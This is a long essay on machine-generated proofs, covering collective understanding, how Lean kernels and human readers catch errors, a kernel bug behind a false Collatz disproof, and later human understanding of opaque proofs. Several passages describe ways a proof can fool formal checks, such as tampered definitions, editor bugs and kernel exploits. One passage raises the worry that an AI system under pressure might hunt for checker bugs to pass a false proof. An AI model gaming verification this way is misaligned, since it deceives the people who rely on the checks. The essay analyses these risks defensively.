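Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing its proof. A person can know a theorem is true by testimony, just as newspaper readers can know the Higgs boson exists by relying on the physicists at CERN. To know the proof, she must understand its shape and key steps, and know how to carry out most of those steps.

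Nobody knows the whole proof of the classification in this sense. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that group theorists nevertheless know it collectively, the way NASA knows how to build a space shuttle. A programmer knows how to design the software, a chemist knows how to make the fuel, and NASA combines their knowledge. Similarly, each author could explain and teach her own part of the classification, and perhaps a dozen people had a fairly detailed overview.

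A group doesn't know a result just because its members each know part of it. The LSE blog post *Who Knows?* describes a hypothetical case in which a physicist confirms a version of string theory and a mathematician proves that parallel universes exist if that version is correct. They never discuss their work, so neither knows that the universes exist. In *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, Habgood-Coote holds that a group knows an answer only if the whole answer is available for the group to act on. On that account, the pair wouldn't know the result until something combined their findings.

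Some philosophers say that one person must be able to survey a proof, or become convinced by going through its steps. The classification leaves them three options: give up the requirement, apply it to groups of people, or deny that anyone has proved the classification. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell recommend applying it to groups of people. De Toffoli and Duede, who want one person to be able to check a proof in principle, face the same choice. If 12 years of reading counts as possible in principle, so does reading the compact edition of the Riemann proof.

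If the requirement is that a group of mathematicians collectively understand a proof, the classification meets it but the Riemann proof does not. At the start of December, nobody understood the arithmetic bound, so number theorists did not collectively understand the whole proof. A 20-author paper is a poor comparison because each of its parts has an author who understands it.

Claude might count as a member of the group because it supplied the decisive idea. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell wrote about a community of people and don't discuss this possibility. But by their description, a member who knows part of a proof can teach it to others. Claude hadn't yet shown that it could do this, since Alpöge called the prose version he had drafted with Claude "slop".

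In a footnote, they say that if nobody alive in 2004 understood some part of the classification, they would count dead group theorists as members of the community. The members would then still know the whole proof between them, but a community could know a proof that no living person can explain, much like an opaque machine proof. Arpan Sadhukhan has a more convincing view in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026). He thinks that collective understanding exists in people who can follow arguments and teach them, so each generation has to renew it, and it can fade while the papers remain available. That fits better with the ageing group theorists' hurry to write down what they knew.

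Small groups now face the same problem with their own work. *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) describes how agents took only a couple of nights to formalize a student's entire bachelor's thesis and part of a paper by the supervisor. The two mathematicians hadn't yet checked the results in detail. The paper proposes software to help a group track what each member knows and what someone has checked. Without it, members may have trouble telling the results they understand from those that are merely in their library.

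Communities also treat the absence of reported discoveries as evidence. Group theorists believe that no simple group is missing from the list partly because someone would have found it by now. On the account that Habgood-Coote and Tanswell take from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, this reasoning works only if reliable people are looking, have had enough time, and would report what they found. The silence of a whole field over decades is much better evidence than one expert's silence, which shows little. John Thompson, asked to imagine that St Peter wouldn't let him into heaven until he found a missing group, thought he would have no chance.

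Nobody has to trust the steps of a formal proof just because no one has objected to them, but most people still trust the formal statement for that reason. This is reasonable for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement many experts had examined. It is much less reasonable for OpenAI's October manuscripts, many of which have had few readers.

### Who is inconsistent

The charge of inconsistency applies to someone who accepts the classification of finite simple groups but dismisses the Riemann code because no single person can survey it. Someone who requires a group of people to understand every part between them can consistently treat the two proofs differently, because one may meet that standard when the other doesn't. The charge also doesn't apply to Serre, who was as strict with group theorists as anyone has been with Claude.

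Existing opacity also doesn't answer the complaint that opaque proofs are of little use. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that a proof is useful as a social vehicle, and that if a graduate student can't get a new mental model from an OpenAI manuscript, its utility is "effectively zero". That is an exaggeration, because mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. But unreadable proofs written by people are also less useful than they could be, so they are no defence of machine-generated ones. Group theorists, for example, accepted the classification of finite simple groups but have spent more than forty years rewriting its proof.

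## Whether human readers or proof checkers catch more errors

A kernel's check is a good reason to accept a theorem only if kernels are good at catching errors. Human readers have failed to notice errors in some proofs for decades, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel also accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture.

### Errors that readers missed

Nobody knows what share of published proofs are wrong. Finding out would require checking every step in a random sample of papers, which until recently was far too much work. Journal corrections give a lower limit, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

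Formalization projects have begun to supply better evidence, although so far they have covered famous theorems, not random ones. In the worst case, the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's agents found 34 serious departures from a published record of 715 papers and books, or about one for every 21 works. By contrast, slides by Lean (2026) report that the team that checked Peter Scholze's theorem made only minor corrections and completed the check without fully understanding the proof.

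The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem turned up even less. An Anthropic model wrote its 13.4 million lines in 11 days, following a 1995 account of Wiles's argument. The code covers prime exponents from 17 upwards, and earlier formal proofs cover the smaller ones. Kevin Buzzard, who was still working on his own formal proof of the theorem, writes in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that, as far as he can tell, the code faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing. He was already 99.9 per cent sure that the proof was right. He worries more about other parts of number theory, where some papers assume results "known to the experts", and he expects autoformalization to expose incomplete arguments.

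All of these theorems were true, so readers were right about the results even where they had missed mistakes in the proofs. But readers may be less reliable on most papers, which only a handful of people read, than on Fermat's Last Theorem, whose truth many mathematicians care about.

A mistake in a widely read paper can go unnoticed for years. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described an example from his own work in 2014. In the early 1990s he wrote a paper that became part of the foundation of motivic cohomology, a branch of algebraic geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the material in Princeton, where Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that his proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma couldn't be saved as stated. A weaker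 and more complicated lemma was enough, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

Another of Voevodsky's mistakes lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to a theorem that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published around 1990. Simpson couldn't say where their proof went wrong, so the error might have been in his counterexample. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013.

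Vladimir Voevodsky blamed undetected errors on the way mathematicians decide what to check. He wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Referees similarly told Line Edslev Andersen that they concentrate on the parts where they suspect an error. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it makes readers most likely to miss mistakes in the parts that look safe, whereas a proof checker's kernel checks every line in the same way.

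### The Kepler conjecture

The referees of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture suspected errors and had plenty of time to look for them. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. After four years, Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, told Hales that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and never would, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the text in 2005 anyway. The referees said they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but nobody had any way to test that figure.

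Hales reduced the infinitely many ways of packing spheres to a finite list of graphs, each describing a way that spheres might cluster around a central one. His programs then ruled out every graph that could have led to a denser packing. If the list had left out a single graph, the proof could have missed a denser packing. No referee could have established by reading that the list was complete, but in 2006 Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow did so using the proof assistant Isabelle, and cut the list from 5,128 graphs to 2,771.

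Hales and his colleagues completed the formal proof of the whole Kepler conjecture in 2014. During that work, in 2010, six of them published a list of errors in the original proof. The referees were therefore right to trust the theorem and to say they couldn't vouch for every detail.

Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years, far more labor than a journal could devote to an ordinary paper. For most of the history of proof assistants, it hardly mattered which method caught more errors, because only human review was practical. In March 2026, however, the company Math Inc. used AI to produce about 500,000 lines of formal proof on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, roughly as many as in the Kepler proof. It announced them about a week after announcing the 8-dimensional case.

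### Buzzard's four questions

A cheap formal proof is worth something only if it proves the right thing. On 12 November 2026, on Xena, Buzzard published four questions that people should ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

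His faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem fails at question 1 because it allows a = b = c = 0. Lean still compiles it, since a false statement can be properly written. But nobody could write a proof of it that Lean would accept, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake.

A wrong statement of a theorem is more dangerous when it happens to be true. Suppose somebody misstated Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that for all positive whole numbers a, b and c there is some n, at least 3, for which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks much like the real theorem, but it is easy to prove. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than both a and b, so c⁴ = ca³ + cb³ is more than a⁴ + b⁴. The equation therefore always fails for n = 3 or n = 4. Lean and every other kernel would accept this proof, even though it doesn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

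The same distinction limits how much Axiom's proof can show about the 5,600 lines of definitions in its statement of the classification. Buzzard writes that those lines are in an AI-generated library, and the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of it. A definition that left out a simple group would have made the theorem impossible to prove. But if a definition were so loose that the list included groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker and still true. The proof can't reveal that mistake, so somebody has to read the definitions.

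Other statements are far shorter. In October, OpenAI released a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the strongest result toward the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a trick.

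In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny runs several checks on seven tiny Lean files, all of which build successfully. One is a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one seems to prove that 1 is prime. Two of the false results rely on an extra axiom or an unfinished proof, which a Lean command that lists the axioms exposes. Another skips the kernel during the build and fails when a kernel is run on the result. The other three tamper with definitions or types. They pass every kernel, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

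People also overstate their results by accident. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the owners of a small website applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind their own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Compiling and comparing

Question 2 can take a lot of computing to answer. The Fermat code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as the whole of Mathlib, even on 96 cores. Buzzard ran it in a sandbox because AI-written code could in principle delete his files. The answer can also change when Lean is updated. Under the newest release, two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files stopped compiling, and eight theorems in the others depended on an axiom that their pages didn't list, although nobody had edited the files.

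A tick in a proof checker's editor does not guarantee that a proof is correct. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found a bug that made Lean's editor show a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with the blue ticks that mark a checked result. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) traces the bug to a function that extracts parts of text strings. The kernel's rules were sound, but people who looked only at the editor would have been fooled.

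People use a program called comparator to answer question 3. Somebody who doesn't trust the code writes a short separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator then tests whether the theorem in the untrusted code is exactly that statement, built on the same definitions. This catches altered definitions like Sonny's as long as the short file is correct, which a person has to check by going back to question 1. When Buzzard ran comparator on the Fermat code, it passed.

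### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Question 4 became urgent in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

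de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains the mistake. Lean users can define new types of object out of old ones. For some complicated definitions, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary definition and checks that. The simpler version left out parameters that the original named but never used, so the kernel never tested whether the expressions in those places made sense. The disproof put a meaningless expression there, derived a contradiction from it, and from that the falsehood of the Collatz conjecture.

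Lean's front end normally processes code before the kernel does and would have caught the expression, but the disproof bypassed the front end. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction on 28 July, and the Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, because of a different bug. Nanoda inspected the expression that Lean neglected but skipped a test on it. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's, and the disproof passed only because Kumar had used a slightly old copy of nanoda. He thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

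Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create Isabelle, says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He likens a second checker to a spare car that people tow everywhere and then find doesn't work either when their own breaks down. He also says that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had bugs that let errors past the kernel.

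The evidence for second checkers improved within days. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them. This answers only part of Paulson's objection, because people had gone looking for these bugs and no false theorem depended on them.

Extra checkers help most if their bugs are unrelated and nobody is searching for a combination of bugs that would get a false proof past all of them. An AI system under pressure to deliver a proof might search for one. Breitner calls this worry theoretical and has not yet seen an agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. The Lean developers have taken it seriously anyway. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, and de Moura describes a "paranoid" mode that runs all of them. He also describes a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes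 corrupted instead of giving a wrong answer.

### The four questions and the Riemann hypothesis

When Alpöge released his proof eight days after Buzzard's post, volunteers had a list of questions to work through. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in order in a joint statement on 21 November.

Experts had already vetted the formal statement for Mathlib. According to this statement, any point where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless the point is a trivial zero or the number 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the statement excludes that point. If the authors had forgotten to exclude the trivial zeros, the statement would have been false and Claude could not have proved it.

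The code compiled, as dozens of people reported. Each got an identical export, a raw file that lists every step of the proof. That made question 3 easier, because everyone was testing the same file. The two tools that matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement were comparator and con-leche's compare mode.

For question 4, the communities ran several checkers on the export: Lean's official kernel, con-leche, its second version con-ron, and others from outside contributors. The export contains no executable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere with the checks. An invalid proof would have needed a different bug in nearly every checker to pass them all, including two that have been proved sound.

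*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives a slightly different account of the same two days. Four kernels other than Lean's own (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) had accepted the export by the morning of 22 November, and Lean's own checker had accepted every file when it checked them one at a time. But the official kernel's run over the full export, which the joint statement lists among the successful checks, had not finished. The statement may refer to the file-by-file run, or it may have listed the full run before it finished.

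This hardly affects the verdict, since four other kernels had finished. Volunteers had also combined Alpöge's theorem with an older formal proof to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. That combination had passed a complete comparator run. The extra kernels still mattered because, as Maier notes, some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's usual front-end checks and relies on the kernel alone, as the Collatz disproof did.

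The joint statement covers only the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge's four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions have their own short statements, which a reader has to compare with what mathematicians mean.

### OpenAI's October release

Nobody had gone through the four questions this way for most of the results that OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced on 6 October. Counts of those results differ, mostly because people count different things. Leech and colleagues count 722 papers on 372 open problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* adds that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Torres repeats Quanta's figure of 377 results, and a revised list or a different grouping of the papers could easily explain the difference of five. OpenAI's smaller releases, which Quanta Magazine lists as ten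 results on 1 August and three on 26 October, are separate.

It is harder to say how much of the release Lean had checked. Buzzard writes that about 45 per cent of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, but he counts 290 theorems with Lean code, perhaps because some theorems are spread over more than one paper. Leech and colleagues say that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. That seems too high if, as Buzzard found, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. Whichever figure is right, more than half of the release had no complete formal proof.

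One of the 38 is a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The accompanying code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive in itself, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. A kernel can't detect this mismatch because the code is a valid proof of the corollary.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within four days of the release, and 14 others needed repairs. The three had no Lean code and were withdrawn because of a sign error. Three papers are too few for a reliable comparison between those with and without Lean code. If errors were unrelated to Lean code, all three would still have fallen in the unformalised 55 per cent about one time in six, and more often if they shared a single mistake. A better argument for proof checkers is that a wrong sign is the kind of error that Lean's kernel rejects and a tired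 reader misses.

A paper's written proof can also be wrong even when its theorem and its Lean code are right. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In one, an AI system takes a correct formal statement and finds any proof of it that Lean accepts, using the written proof as a guide. In the other, it translates the written proof step by step. Only the second task tests the written argument, and people often mistake success at the first for success at the second.

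Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a student who reads the paper learns an argument that Lean never checked. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result covers all possible texts, including contrived ones, so it doesn't show how often a good translator would make mistakes on an ordinary paper. The Navier–Stokes mismatch is more worrying because it occurred in the proof of a prominent result.

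### Masullo's 940 pages

On the day Alpöge released his code, mathematicians also received a human proof to check. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft of Alessandro Masullo's *The Music of the Primes*. The 940-page draft took about 12 years and claims to prove a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis than Alpöge's. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that it was "all human, with no AI", that Masullo's former supervisor Brian Conrad had been going through it closely for months, and that it was "so far looking good". The original plan was to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish it.

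About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of various AI models. He said these had to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof (IANS, 2026). According to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), the mathematician John Baez collected the reports on his blog. One important calculation may be wrong, and one inference doesn't hold. The part that should have drawn the final conclusion contained only placeholder text, with no statement or proof of the main theorem. By 25 November, Masullo had said that the draft was in no condition to submit and that he knew it had many errors, but he maintained that the mathematics was complete. Conrad said that the draft was undergoing major revision.

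An expert reader had Masullo's draft for several months, and AI-assisted readers had it for several days. The draft is not a proof, but nobody has shown that it can't become one.

Conrad had already sent extensive comments and may have known about some of the same problems, so it would be unfair to conclude that AI readers did in eight hours what he couldn't do in months. AI systems' error reports also aren't always reliable. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), says he had received several such analyses of the draft but didn't take their "serious" errors at face value, because ChatGPT often makes serious objections to mistakes that are easy to fix. He doubted the draft for other reasons, having heard years earlier that Masullo was also claiming several other famous results.

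AI-assisted reading is much faster than human reading, but like human reading, it can find reasons to doubt a proof without being able to rule out errors. Vakil had hoped that people would formalize the draft. Doing so would settle whether the proof is correct, but whoever formalized it would first have to supply the missing ending.

### What gets past each check

| Error | Human reader | Proof checker |
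|---|---|---|
| A false step in a routine-looking part of a long proof | Often misses it, sometimes for decades | Catches it, unless the checker has a bug |
| A gap that "the experts" could fill | Often lets it pass on purpose | Rejects the proof until somebody fills it |
| A formal statement that is false | Catches it if the definitions are short | Rejects every attempted proof |
| A formal statement that is true but too weak | Catches it if the definitions are short | Misses it |
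| Code that proves less than the paper claims | Catches it by comparing the two | Misses it, unless somebody supplies the right statement |
| A mistake in the prose beside correct code | Catches some | Misses it |
| A bug in the checker | Can't see it by reading the proof | Another checker usually catches it |

Proof checkers are much better than human readers at catching mistakes inside a proof. Specialists missed Walter's false claim about finite groups for 40 years, while Axiom's agents ran into it within 24 days because they couldn't get Lean to accept it. The only comparable failure in Lean lasted three days after Kumar published his disproof.

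That comparison makes Lean look somewhat more reliable than it is, since a disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract attention. A bug that let through a false lemma in an obscure paper might have lasted much longer. Still, a bogus proof can pass Lean only if it triggers a bug, whereas a human author can make a mistake on any page.

Only human readers can notice that a correct proof proves the wrong statement, because a proof checker has no access to what the author meant. Checking that the formal statement matches the intended one takes little work for the Riemann hypothesis and a lot for the classification of finite simple groups. A number theorist who cannot follow the arithmetic bound at all can still tell whether nine lines of Lean describe the zeta function.

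## Whether opaque proofs can be understood later

On 2 December 2026 nobody could explain the arithmetic bound in the Riemann proof, but the proof was only twelve days old. If people usually come to understand machine proofs eventually, the lack of an explanation at release mostly reflects how new the proof is, and it would be fairer to ask for one some years later. For decades computers have been finding proofs that people struggled to follow, so there is a record to check, though it is short.

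### Machine proofs that people worked through

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three equations, two of which only say that order and grouping don't matter in a sum. Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

If + means "or" and n means "not", the left-hand side means "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is equivalent to x. So the equation is true in Boolean algebra. The open question was whether all the other laws follow from it, and neither Robbins nor Huntington could find a proof.

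McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, describes how on 10 October 1996, after searching for about eight days, EQP, a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof that every Robbins algebra is Boolean. The proof relied on earlier work by Steve Winker, who had shown in the early 1980s that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP proved that such a pair always exists.

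The computer proof of the Robbins conjecture has only about 15 steps, but some use substitutions so complicated that hardly anyone could check them by hand. Fitelson (1997), in *Proof of Robbins' Conjecture*, used the software Mathematica to spell out each step, and had this reconstruction ready by 20 January, about three months after the proof was found. McCune's own journal paper that year gave simpler proofs. Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, rewrote the algebra in a different notation, which he says lets people fill in and understand the computer's proof. People could therefore follow the steps within a few months, but an account written to help them understand the proof took about five years.

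Experts understood one of the major proofs of 2026 much faster. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the 7/8 result about the zeta function's zeros, was part of OpenAI's release of 6 October. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had unpacked it by 19 October. They found that it relied on unnoticed connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who were among the people working to understand the proof, had pioneered some of its techniques and so already knew much of what they needed.

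Later the same month, on 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a Lean proof. Under the hypothesis, the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT, the version of a SAT solver's problem in which each condition involves at most three variables, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. It probably helped that one can refute this hypothesis with an algorithm. Anyone who finds a simpler algorithm that is fast enough has a simpler refutation, even without following the original.

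Specialists can understand some machine proofs from the start. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

Proofs by SAT solvers look less promising because they are very long searches, but people have reduced one to something readable. It concerns colouring the whole numbers from 1 to n with three colours so that no x, y and z of the same colour satisfy x + 2y = z. This is possible up to n = 42 but not for n = 43. For the equation x + (k − 1)y = z, with k at least 3, the first n for which it is impossible is k³ + 2k² − 2. The original proof, by Chang, De Loera and Wesley, covered every such k at once, using a solver's certificate that contains 685 polynomials in k and 9,468 relations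 between them.

*A 33-polynomial proof of a three-color Rado number formula* (Khamseh and Safareh, 2026) needs only 33 polynomials and 144 relations. The proof splits into 62 cases and uses two elementary rules, so a patient reader can check it by hand. A 62-case proof is not especially illuminating, but the smaller proof did expose some structure. Eight of the polynomials are indispensable, because removing any one of them, even from a pool of 910 candidates, leaves no contradiction. For k = 3 their values are 1, 3, 9, 11, 33, 35, 41 and 43. The first seven are the places where a new block of colour begins in a colouring that works up to 42, and the colouring fails at 43. The pattern was presumably present in the 685 polynomials too, but it would have been hard to see.

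### Theorems that people proved again in another way

Mathematicians can also ignore an opaque proof and find a different one, as happened with the Erdős discrepancy problem.

Erdős conjectured in the 1930s that every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has the following property. For any limit C, there is a whole number d such that the running total of every dth term (the dth, the 2dth, the 3dth and so on) eventually goes above C or below −C.

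For C = 1, a short proof shows that twelve terms are enough to break the limit. If every sum stays between −1 and 1, then any sum with an even number of terms must be 0. So x₂ₙ is always the opposite of xₙ, and each odd-numbered term is the opposite of the next one. This gives x₃ + x₆ = 0 and x₁₂ = −x₆ = x₅ = −x₁₀ = x₉. The sum x₃ + x₆ + x₉ + x₁₂ is therefore twice x₉, which is 2 or −2 and so outside the limit.

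The case C = 2 is far harder. In *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, Konev and Lisitsa (2014) used SAT solvers to find a sequence of 1,160 terms that stays within the limit and to prove that no sequence of 1,161 terms does. The proof filled 13 gigabytes. They compared its size to that of the whole of Wikipedia and called for a compact proof that people could comprehend. *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties* reports that by May 2014 they had cut their proof to less than a tenth of its original size, partly in the hope that a smaller proof would help people spot patterns and useful lemmas.

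The University of Liverpool's press release, *Maths problem solved but it's impossible to check*, quotes the researchers as saying that someone might still find a solution people could understand. The title's claim that the solution is impossible to check goes too far. *large proofs*, a blog post from the French computing institute Inria, points out that people could gain confidence in the result by verifying the program that checks the proof file.

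*The Erdős discrepancy problem* (Tao, 2015) proved the conjecture for every limit C, 19 months after the 13-gigabyte file. The proof also covers sequences of vectors of length 1 in place of +1 and −1.

An example gives some idea of why the conjecture is true. In this sequence, a term is +1 if its position leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and −1 if it leaves remainder 2. If the position is a multiple of 3, the term is the same as the one at a third of that position. The +1s and −1s nearly cancel, so the sums grow very slowly, but they grow without limit because the sum of the first n terms equals the number of 1s when n is written in base 3. The first 13 terms add up to 3, since 13 is 111 in base 3, and the first 1,093 terms add up to 7. Tao first reduced the problem to sequences with a multiplicative pattern, in which the terms at positions m and n determine the term at mn. He then showed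 that any such sequence whose sums stayed small would have to resemble examples like this one, and that a more complicated version of the base-3 calculation still makes the sums grow.

Tao's proof came from an earlier online collaboration called Polymath5 and from a theorem about multiplicative functions that he had just proved, not from the 13-gigabyte file. He mentions the solver's result as a numerical example. His proof shows why every sequence eventually fails, but it doesn't explain why the longest sequence for C = 2 has exactly 1,160 terms, since any explicit bound from his methods would probably be far too weak. For that number, mathematicians still have only the solver's search.

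Something similar happened to the largest proof in the record. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = d², such as 3, 4 and 5. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) asked whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is a single colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Later that year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* described how a second team rebuilt the proof and ran a formally verified checker on it. That took 2,608 days of processor time.

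Ten years passed before anyone had a proof that a person could read. Leng (2026), in *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*, starts from a simple observation. Write the colours as +1 and −1, and let c(a) be the colour of a. If the three numbers in a triple don't all have the same colour, two of them agree and the third differs, so

c(a)c(b) + c(a)c(d) + c(b)c(d) = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

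If a colouring avoids one-coloured triples, the three products add up to −1 for every triple, and therefore also on average. Leng averages over a carefully chosen family of triples and shows that the average of each product tends to a square, which can't be negative. Three such numbers can't add up to −1, so the colouring is impossible because its colours would have to disagree more often than they can.

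ChatGPT found this proof. Leng had first asked it to settle the problem for any number of colours, but after ten hours it had made no progress. He then asked for a new proof of the two-colour case and rewrote the answer in more detail and in a different formalism. In *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers*, Xiao (2026) mentions a second proof from the same year, by Wesley, which needs only linear algebra and counting. Xiao adds that the problem is still open for three or more colours.

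Leng's proof doesn't give the number 7,825, just as Tao's doesn't give 1,161. Leng's proof could hardly have appeared much earlier, because it relies on tools for multiplicative functions that other mathematicians developed over the last decade or so. The lack of these concepts explains part of the ten-year wait.

### Understanding that came from writing the Lean code

Peter Scholze came to understand his own convoluted proof better while other people were checking it in Lean. The theorem, from his work with Dustin Clausen, involves "liquid" vector spaces and was meant to support a new foundation for analysis. In December 2020, Scholze challenged others to check the proof. A team led by Johan Commelin had checked the hardest part within six months and finished the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022.

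Scholze wrote on Buzzard's Xena blog in June 2021 that he had learned what makes his proof work from the project to check it in Lean. The proof takes a detour from the real numbers into a number system built from series, and he hadn't understood why it had to. To check one step in Lean, the team had to write out a good deal of convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents. This work made him realise that the detour turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex problem over the whole numbers.

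This is good evidence that formalizing a proof can lead to understanding, but people wrote that code, and Scholze answered their questions as they went. The insight came from the work of getting the kernel to accept each step. When AI agents write millions of lines of Lean in a few weeks, nobody has to do that work, and a reader of the finished files is in a much worse position to understand the proof than Scholze was.

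### An axiom that its discoverer can't explain

Stephen Wolfram, who created Mathematica, has a theorem much like Robbins's. One can build all of Boolean algebra from a single operation, written a·b here, which means "not both a and b". On 29 January 2000 he found that all its laws follow from one equation:

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

Anyone can confirm that the operation satisfies this equation by trying the eight combinations of true and false. The proof that derives the laws from the equation is much harder to follow. It has 307 steps, and Wolfram printed it in tiny type in a 2002 book to fit it on two pages. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, published in January 2025, he wrote that nobody, himself included, had made much progress in understanding it.

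He had tried quite hard, concentrating on the derivation of a·b = b·a, which takes 104 steps. He looked for familiar intermediate results, but apart from a·b = b·a itself, even the simple lemmas that the proof uses most don't seem to appear in the mathematical literature. Naming the most common expressions didn't help. Other theorem provers gave much the same proof. He also asked language models, which produced wrong proofs or fluent essays with no detail. That test is nearly two years old, so it is very weak evidence of what current models could do.

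Wolfram suspects that no explanation exists and that the theorem just happens to be true. This fits his general view that the quickest way to learn the outcome of many processes is to run them step by step. This is a guess, though, and he also set the proof as a challenge to other people. The four-colour theorem has lacked an explanation for even longer. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, says that it still has no proof that shows why it is true.

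### Why no limit on length is safe

Logic limits how far people can shorten proofs. Let n be the number of symbols in a statement, and let f(n) be any function that a computer can calculate, such as 1,000n, 2ⁿ or something that grows much faster. There are provable statements whose shortest proof has more than f(n) symbols.

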